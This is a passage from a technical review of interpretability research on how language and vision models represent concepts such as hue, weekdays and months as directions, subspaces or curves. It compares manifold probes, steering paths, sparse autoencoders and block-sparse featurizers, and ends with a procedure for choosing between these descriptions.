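Shuffling the labels as a control raised the stress for dates in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from about 0.05 to 0.43. The stress stays well below 1 because even random positions on a circle have roughly the right distances on average. Two unrelated arrangements of points on the same circle would have a stress of about 0.38, so 0.3 would be a poor result even though it is far from 1.

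They also added noise to the embedding of a date in the first layer. Noise in the few dimensions the method found made the answers less accurate, while noise in a random subspace of the same size had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses something in the dimensions the method found, but it doesn't show that the circular arrangement matters.

### A hue circle in Qwen2.5-VL

UKP Lab's *Emergence of the Color Manifold in Qwen2.5-VL* applies the method to hue in a model that takes both images and text. The notebook uses 60 plain colour images and 360 textured ones, with hues spaced evenly around the hue circle, and represents each image as 2,048 numbers. It fits each shape to four fifths of the images and scores the fit on the rest, with 1 as a perfect score.

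| Shape | Plain, test | Textured, test | Plain, cross-validation | Textured, cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.919 | 0.941 | 0.505 | 0.526 |
| Semicircle | 0.800 | 0.797 | 0.688 | 0.596 |
| Line | 0.646 | 0.692 | 0.684 | 0.522 |

The circle scored clearly higher than the semicircle on the test images, but the semicircle scored higher in cross-validation within the training images. Having slightly fewer images to train on can hardly explain a fall from 0.94 to 0.53. The two stages may have scored the fit differently, or cross-validation may have left out consecutive blocks of hues, which is a much harder task. The test set contained every fifth hue, so each test image had close neighbours on both sides in the training set. The high test scores therefore show that the fitted circle works between known hues, but not that it extends to a missing part of the colour wheel.

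The choice of layer is also uninformative. UKP Lab chose the last layer because a circle fitted to all the images had a stress of at most 0.000006 in that layer. With 2,048 dimensions and at most 360 images, any shape would fit them almost perfectly.

The notebook describes its last experiment as causal steering, but it doesn't run the model on the changed embeddings. It fits a linear decoder from the embeddings to red, green and blue values, moves an embedding 85% of the way from blue to red, and decodes a hue of 349.4 degrees. This result follows from arithmetic alone, because the decoder is linear and fits the images perfectly. It must return 85% of red (1, 0, 0) plus 15% of blue (0, 0, 1), which is (0.85, 0, 0.15) and has a hue of 349.4 degrees.

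A useful extra baseline would be the average pixel colour of each image. The red, green and blue values of fully saturated hues form a closed loop, so a circle in the embeddings could be a copy of that loop in the input.

### Steering along a curve

In the toy space, a straight path from red at (1, 0) to the opposite hue at (−1, 0) passes through grey at (0, 0). Moving round the circle instead produces the hues in between. A straight path between closer hues also loses some colour. The midpoint between hues of 0 and 90 degrees is (0.5, 0.5), which has the right hue of 45 degrees but is only 0.71 from the centre instead of 1.

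*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar side effect in Llama-3.2-1B. The researchers gave the model lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched that distribution. The embeddings for means from 300 to 700 lay on a curve. When the researchers steered in a straight line from 300 towards 700, the predictions had a much larger spread by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve changed the mean but kept the spread close to 100.

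In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the embeddings at layer 28 to 64 dimensions with PCA, averaged them for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the probabilities the model normally gives to each possible answer.

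For each pair of answers, they replaced the model's embedding with 50 points in turn along the curve or along a straight line. To measure how unnatural the resulting outputs were, they used the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

between a steered output p and the nearest point q on the curve of normal outputs, added up along the path. For example, suppose a normal answer of Tuesday gives Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. An output of 0.15, 0.7 and 0.15 is only 0.007 away from it, while one split equally between Monday and Wednesday is 0.80 away.

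| Task | Unnaturalness, curve | Unnaturalness, straight line | Distance correlation, curve | Distance correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Steering along the straight line was on average 2.8 times as unnatural as steering along the curve. The most likely answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. Distances between answers along the embedding curve also matched distances along the output curve better than straight-line distances did (last two columns).

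Both paths end at the same average embedding, so the choice between them matters for stopping partway but not for replacing Tuesday with Friday. The comparison also favours the curve, because it passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, while the straight line uses only those for Tuesday and Friday. Comparing the curve with a path of straight steps from each day to the next, which would use the same averages, would show how much the smooth curve itself contributes.

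Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the normal outputs and searched for embeddings that would produce it. These embeddings followed the curve with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This is good evidence that the curve matters to the outputs, because they selected the embeddings only by the outputs they produced. However, layer 28 is close to the end of the model, and the geometry of earlier layers may be less tied to the outputs.

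Two other tasks had a less familiar structure. In one, the prompt was a random walk on a grid of arbitrary words, and the model had to predict which word could come next. The embeddings formed a curved sheet, and moving along one dimension of the sheet changed the horizontal position on the grid but barely changed the vertical position. In the other, a small video model predicted the next frame of a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along a straight line produced blurred images and then a sudden jump.

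For the car, distances along the embedding and output curves had a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But the model doesn't output probabilities for the car's position. Wurgaft and colleagues computed them from the distances between embeddings, so some agreement was inevitable. The images are more convincing evidence because the model generated them itself.

All these experiments use concepts whose values have a known order and that the model can give as answers. The researchers leave open whether more abstract behaviour, such as refusal or flattery, has a comparable curve.

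### A partial replication

An independent replication of *The Shape of Beliefs* reproduced its main pattern, including the curve for different means and the increase in spread under straight-line steering. It did not reproduce the size of one result about linear probes.

Sarfati and colleagues trained a classifier with a separate weight vector for each mean. They reported that the vector for a mean of 350 could be predicted from those for 300 and 400, and took this as evidence that the vectors form one continuous family. In the replication, the cosines between predicted and actual vectors were substantially lower than reported. They remained lower with different probes, layers and interpolation methods, and with the original code. The vectors still changed smoothly with the mean, so the qualitative claim held.

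The original interpolation formula solves a system of equations involving the cosines between all the probes, but for a value halfway between two neighbours, the solution is just the average of the neighbours' vectors. If the middle vector has a cosine of 0.5 with each neighbour and the neighbours are perpendicular to each other, their average has a cosine of 0.71 with the middle vector. A fairly high cosine can therefore result from similarity between neighbours alone.

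The replication also found that the number of dimensions the probes occupy depends partly on how the probes are trained, not only on the embeddings. In the original paper, this number rose through the layers and fell at the last one. Training the same probes with a different optimisation algorithm removed the fall and gave a low number at every layer.

### When a flexible curve fits noise

A method that chooses its own shape can fit noise more easily than a linear probe. Modell's training set had about 14,751 works, and Llama 2-7b's embeddings have 4,096 numbers. If the embeddings were unrelated to release dates, an unpenalised regression on a fixed target would still have a training R² of about 4,096/14,751, or 0.28. Letting the method choose its target from about 280 basis functions raises this further. For random data, the best R² is approximately

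(√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

with a = 4,096/14,751 and b = 280/14,751, which gives 0.41. Modell's R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 would mean little if they came from the training set. On new works, unrelated embeddings would give an R² of 0 or below, so the same values are evidence of a real signal.

The bending penalty also reduces overfitting. For a wave that makes k turns round the hue circle, the penalty is proportional to k⁴, so it is 10,000 times larger for ten turns than for one. But the penalty favours smooth functions, and a series of smooth, uncorrelated functions tends to look like waves whatever the data, so the evidence for a curve is how well its functions predict new examples, not how regular they look. Modell estimates that the method may need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, and suggests reducing the embeddings with PCA when fewer are available.

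Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, shape and penalties, gives a baseline. For concepts with few values, such as weekdays, it also helps to keep each day's examples together and shuffle only the order of the days, because a smooth curve can pass through seven averages in any order. There are 360 ways to arrange seven days in a loop, ignoring starting point and direction, so the chance that the calendar order would happen to give the shortest loop is 1 in 360.

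**Leaving out one value** tests whether the bend is real. One can fit the curve without Wednesday, then check whether it predicts Wednesday's actual average more closely than the midpoint between Tuesday and Thursday does. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, that midpoint is 0.38 from Wednesday, while a circle fitted to the other six days passes exactly through Wednesday. Months are closer together on such a circle, so the midpoint is off by only 0.13 and the test needs more precise averages.

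**Leaving out an arc** is a stricter test than leaving out every fifth hue. In the toy space, a circular probe trained without any hues between 90 and 180 degrees still predicts them exactly. A model with a separate coordinate for each narrow range of hues would fail this test, because the coordinates for the middle of the arc would be zero throughout training and the probe would have no useful weights for them. It would still pass the test on every fifth hue if the ranges overlapped, since the probe could predict each missing hue from its neighbours. Failing the arc test doesn't prove that there is no loop, because a real loop may bend into dimensions that the other hues barely use.

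Competing shapes should be compared on the same test examples, with the same number of dimensions available to each. For hue, the obvious candidates are a line, a semicircle and a circle. A useful control assigns each hue a random position in the plane. Suppose a linear map is tested on new images of hues it was trained on, and it predicts the random positions nearly as well as positions on the circle. Then the embeddings distinguish the individual hues, and a good fit to a circle on those images is little evidence of how the model arranges them.

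## Choosing between a direction, a subspace and a curve

Even a circle that passes these tests has several correct descriptions. For hue in the toy colour space, an analyst could report two directions (one for the cosine and one for the sine), the subspace that contains them (a plane), the circle within that plane, or a dozen overlapping detectors (one for reds, one for oranges and so on). All four descriptions fit the same embeddings, and researchers disagree about which one best describes how a model stores a concept.

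### Representations that don't split

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al.) defines when a multidimensional representation is a single unit. A representation is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, while dog breeds might never be active together if each breed has its own direction and a text mentions only one. A representation that can't be split in either way is irreducible.

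In the toy space, texture and lightness are independent, so the plane they span is reducible to two directions. Hue is irreducible because its scores on any two perpendicular axes in the hue plane are dependent, and most hues have a non-zero score on both. For example, a hue that scores 1 on one axis must score 0 on the other.

Real embeddings rarely fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. One measure is the least information that one part gives about the other under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow straight band. Days of the week are hard to judge by this second measure because a line can always pass through two of the seven points, or 29% of them. Evidence for a circle is stronger if the model also places times between the days. In Mistral 7B, "very late on Monday" lay further towards Tuesday on the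 circle, and "very early on Monday" lay further towards Sunday.

To search for representations that need more than one direction, researchers grouped sparse autoencoder (SAE) directions with high cosine similarity and rebuilt the embeddings from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the groups for days, months and the years of the twentieth century formed circles. Out of 1,000 groups, they ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on two measures combined. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component represented intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone. The researchers don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

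They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing, so finding a circle is not evidence that a model can calculate with it.

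Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe to the first five principal components of the embedding of the day or month in Mistral and Llama. They then moved the embedding to the circle's point for a different day or month and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the model's answer almost as much as swapping in the whole embedding from a prompt about that day or month. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle around the circle.

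These experiments are good evidence that the plane encodes the day of the week. They don't show that the plane is a single unit, because two directions the model always uses together would give the same result. For example, suppose each possible answer j gets a linear score, r cos(θ − θⱼ), from a point at angle θ and distance r from the centre. The answer with the highest score then depends only on θ, as in Mistral.

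The planes from SAE groups also worked for steering. At layer 8 of Mistral, a probe in the SAE plane made the new answer more likely than the old one by 2.01 in log odds, compared with 2.58 for an ordinary circular probe. When the researchers applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the SAE version still reached 2.32, while the ordinary one had almost no effect. The SAE group may therefore give a more stable subspace than the labelled examples.

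### What "linear" means in the dispute

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* goes further than Engels and colleagues, arguing that networks often don't represent the world as a set of clean directions. One of its examples is the simulated car, whose position lies on a curve in the model's embeddings. Another is a curve for words that more or less rhyme with "-ore", running from "door" through "car" to "wire". Goodfire lists 23 SAE directions that together rebuild this curve. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation and right triangles, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire doesn't report a steering test for the curve, so the example shows that the labels miss a pattern but not that the model uses it.

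Part of the disagreement is about what "linear" means. Goodfire uses it to mean that each concept is a direction and its intensity is the distance along it, and acknowledges that other definitions allow curves. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace, but non-linear in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

Modell, who introduced the Manifold Probe, argues that curves are compatible with both linear access and superposition. Linear scores can recover the cosine and sine of a hue, and points on several curves can be added just as multiples of several directions can.

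Curves do take up more room. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions are enough to read features stored along random directions. Without noise, if k of m features are active, every score is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of dimensions is at least

(2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions that is enough grows in proportion to k, the number of active features. In the guarantee by Garg and colleagues, it grows with k² because the guarantee must hold for every possible combination of features. With 10 of 100,000 features active, an error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, 1,345 dimensions are enough. If every concept were a circle, each would need a cosine and a sine, so 20 of 200,000 features would be active and the number would rise to about 2,800, which is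 still below the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2.

### The evidence on the strong form

The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis is that models represent all their concepts as directions. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues treat this claim as falsifiable and conclude that counterexamples have refuted it under the one-direction definition. They list six studies with counterexamples, including the circles for days and months, spirals for numbers in addition problems, and concentric shapes for a token's position in a recurrent network, an older kind of language model.

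The survey also lists eleven studies with supporting examples, including sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective and the latitude of places. Such examples, however many there are, can only support the weak form, that some concepts are directions. Whether a concept is a direction can also depend on the training data. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a direction for relations whose members often occur together in text, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings, such as companies and their chief executives.

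Some of the counterexamples are more serious than others. Circles and spirals contradict the claim that each concept has one dimension, but they fit Olah's other claim, that contributions add up and scale with intensity. Concentric shapes may contradict that claim too, because if the distance from the centre gives a token's position, it can't also measure intensity.

### How sparse autoencoders cover a curve

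An SAE can rebuild a curve accurately without having a feature for it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, by a Goodfire team led by Bhalla and Fel, describes three ways this can happen. In compact capture, a few directions span the subspace that contains the curve. In shattering, many directions each cover a short stretch of the curve. In dilution, many directions overlap, and each point uses more of them than necessary.

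The hue circle illustrates all three options. It lies in a plane, which two directions would span if activations could be negative. An SAE's activations can't be negative, so the table uses four directions for compact capture, two opposite ones along each axis.

| Coverage of the hue circle | Directions | Active per swatch | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact capture | 4 | at most 2 | 0 |
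| Shattering | 12 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Dilution | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The error in the second row arises because a hue can be up to 15 degrees from the nearest of twelve evenly spaced directions, and sin 15° = 0.26. An SAE limited to one active direction for hue can therefore reduce its error by adding more directions, even though four would be enough if two could be active at once.

Bhalla and colleagues first tested this on artificial 128-dimensional embeddings, which they made by adding points from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. SAEs with 512 directions captured the shapes best when limited to about four directions per embedding. A smaller limit shattered the shapes, and a larger one diluted them.

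They then trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B. For each known curve, they added SAE features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The fit kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies, as dilution predicts. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the last digit, so they became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

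An SAE feature can be misleading when viewed on its own. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives the example of a temperature curve, with a feature labelled as cold weather at one end and another labelled as extreme heat at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither shows that the features belong to one scale. Goodfire still considers SAEs useful for breaking embeddings into parts.

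Steering with a feature for a single hue can move a representation off the curve. Suppose hues lie on a circle of radius 1, with a red swatch at (1, 0), and we add one unit of the direction for a hue of 90 degrees, (0, 1). The result is (1, 1), which has a hue of only 45 degrees and lies 1.41 from the centre, possibly farther out than any colour the model was trained on.

Tiling could also explain some of the instability of SAEs. Rotating all twelve hue directions by 10 degrees covers the circle equally well, so two training runs can produce different features for the same circle. Concepts with named values, such as months, may be more stable because the boundaries between those values give the features a natural place to divide.

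To see the whole curve, someone has to find which features belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but this can fail because directions that span a plane may be perpendicular, and directions on opposite sides of a circle point opposite ways. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which features are active together. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i is active and −1 if not, and fit the model

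p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

which physicists know as the Ising model. Each h accounts for how often a feature is active, and each J measures the direct link between two features after allowing for all the others. Features that jointly span a curve have positive links. Features that divide it between them have strongly negative ones, because they are seldom active together. Both kinds of link can therefore reveal a group.

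In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, these links and a simpler measure of joint activation separated the groups most clearly, but similarity of direction did not. The method also found a curve that nobody had looked for, which seemed to represent how uncertain scientific measurements are. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround because features that respond to several things make the links less clear.

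### Rebuilding circles from single directions

Peng and colleagues defend the opposite position. In their theory of atomic features, every embedding is a sparse sum of contributions along fixed directions. They argue that circles are consistent with this theory because features that tend to be active together can produce a circle by themselves.

For their first reconstruction, they embedded the 366 dates from "January 1" to "December 31" with Gemini Embedding 2, then applied PCA to only the activations of twelve month-related features from their largest SAE. For the second, they used 374 colours, written as hex codes, and eight colour features. In both cases, the activations reproduced the kind of curved shape that PCA shows in the full embeddings. The calculation did not use the features' directions, so the shape came only from the pattern of activations.

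Suppose, for example, that four features stand for the seasons. Midwinter has the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), midspring has (0, 1, 0, 0), and the turn from winter to spring has (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), with the rest of the year following the same pattern. The four midseason points are all 1.41 apart, so by themselves they have no order. When we include the four turning points, the first two principal components each account for 37.5% of the variance and the third for 25%. Plotting the first two against each other gives a closed loop with the seasons in order, because neighbouring features overlap.

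Peng and colleagues chose the features and the colours by inspecting the data, and they compared the shapes by eye. They also left out pale, dark and greyish colours, some of which could have filled the inside of the ring. The inputs were hex codes, so similarities between the codes' characters could again have contributed to the shape. However, they avoided features that seemed to respond to patterns in the codes, and the eight they chose also responded to colours in multilingual text and paintings.

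The reconstructions show that single-direction features are enough to describe these curves, but not that the features are more basic than the curves, since Bhalla and colleagues would also expect a group of local detectors to rebuild a circle. Peng and colleagues prove that the atomic features are unique, but the proof assumes that every combination of features occurs, up to the maximum number an input can use. Features that each cover part of a hue circle break this assumption for single colours, because no colour is both red and cyan, although a longer text could mention both.

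The theory would gain more support if steering with the features for the twelve months predicted a model's calendar answers better than steering in the circle's plane. Nobody has yet reported this comparison.

### Block-sparse featurizers

If the features of a curve belong together, a method could learn them as a group from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do this with block-sparse featurizers. A block is a small set of directions that the method switches on or off together. The featurizer computes a short list of coordinates z for each block, keeps the k blocks whose coordinates have the greatest length ‖z‖, and rebuilds the embedding as

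x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where the rows of D_g are the directions in block g. Unlike SAE activations, the coordinates can be negative.

A block for hue in the toy space would have the coordinates (cos h, sin h). The length of this vector shows whether a swatch has a hue, and its angle gives the hue. An SAE feature has only one number to represent both.

On artificial sums of circles, spheres and other shapes, three versions of the method recovered each shape with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97. An SAE reached about 0.53, and the best possible score was 0.99. The test favours blocks because the researchers built the data from the same assumption as the method, so results from real models are more informative.

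For the image model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues compared how many bits each method needs to describe an embedding to a given accuracy. Grouping directions into blocks reduces the number of bits because one label selects several directions. Naming one of four two-direction blocks takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while naming any two of eight separate directions takes log₂ 28 = 4.8 bits. Larger blocks have more coordinates to record, which limits the reduction. The total was lowest for blocks of two to four directions, and blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested.

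They also measured how many dimensions each block used, with the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. It is 1 for a line and 2 for an evenly filled circle. The average stayed near 3 even when blocks had 16 dimensions available. In a blog post about the work, *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun conclude that most concepts in these vision models have several dimensions.

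That conclusion may be too strong. Once a block is active, its extra dimensions don't count towards the limit k, so training rewards putting any concepts that often occur together into one block. A block with a stable rank of 3 could contain one three-dimensional concept or three one-dimensional ones. Engels and colleagues' reducibility test could help tell these apart. Still, the blocks left most of their 16 dimensions nearly unused, so the reward for filling them can't be the whole explanation.

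The clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older image model with well-known neurons that detect curved lines. Each neuron responds to a narrow range of orientations, and SAE features fill some of the gaps between them. A single block covered all orientations. As the curve turned through 360 degrees, 59% of the block's variance followed a wave with one cycle, 18% a wave with two and 12% a wave with three. The two-cycle wave explains why some neurons respond equally to a curve and the same curve turned by 180 degrees. Any smooth response that repeats after a full turn should produce waves, so the stronger evidence for a single unit is that one block stayed active at every orientation.

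In DINOv3, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on an object and another tracked the amount of shadow, across twelve computer-generated objects lit from different angles. The researchers chose these two blocks because they ranked highest for tracking the lighting, so new objects would be a better test. In the image generator SDXL, changing the position within a block produced pretzels with different twists or hats with different brims. The researchers showed example images but did not score them against SAE steering.

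All these results are for images. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be a poor match for language and video, where features may depend on order in time or on a hierarchy.

### A decision procedure

Several descriptions can be correct, so the choice should depend on how the analyst plans to use the result. A direction is the simplest, followed by a subspace and then a curve. The analyst should test all three on the same held-out groups and report the simplest one that performs within sampling error of the best.

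| Purpose | Test that separates the options | Direction | Subspace | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Accuracy on new groups | One linear score does as well as a non-linear probe | Several scores together do better | Distance from a curve does better still |
| Explain | Prediction of left-out values, then a change inside the model | One score predicts the value | The value needs several scores, and the inputs fill the space between them | The inputs stay near a curve that also predicts left-out values |
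| Steer | The model's outputs along the way | Adding a vector gives the intended result | The result depends on setting several scores together | Straight paths give unnatural results partway |

**To detect a property**, one can start with an ordinary linear probe and compare it with a small neural network. If they do equally well, a direction is enough, even if the concept lies on a curve. For example, a single direction can separate warm colours from cool ones, and a single SAE feature may be enough to find texts about April. If the neural network does better, one can try a probe on several scores or their squares, as with the grey swatches.

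**To explain how a model stores a concept**, a researcher can add linear scores until predictions on new examples stop improving. For hue, this happens at two scores. If a rotation then splits the subspace into independent parts, as with texture and lightness, it is better to report separate directions.

If it doesn't split, plotting new inputs in the subspace shows whether they fill it or stay near a curve. The answer can depend on which inputs the dataset contains. If the toy space also had pastel swatches with a saturation s between 0 and 1, at (s cos h, s sin h), they would fill the disc. The better description would then be a plane, with hue as the angle and saturation as the distance from the centre. A dataset of only fully saturated colours would show just the circle at the disc's edge.

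Showing that the model uses the concept also requires changing its internal activations. Moving the embedding to the position for another value, while replacing everything outside the subspace with its average, tests whether the subspace is enough. Varying the distance from the centre as well as the angle tests whether the curve matters. For the choice of weekday in Mistral, the angle mattered rather than the distance, so the plane adequately describes that computation.

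The best way **to steer a model** depends on whether the intermediate values matter. To replace Tuesday with Friday, it is enough to add the difference between their average embeddings. To stop partway or move smoothly through the values, it is worth comparing a straight path, a path of short straight steps between neighbouring averages, and a smooth curve. If the short steps keep the outputs as natural as the curve does, the list of averages is enough.
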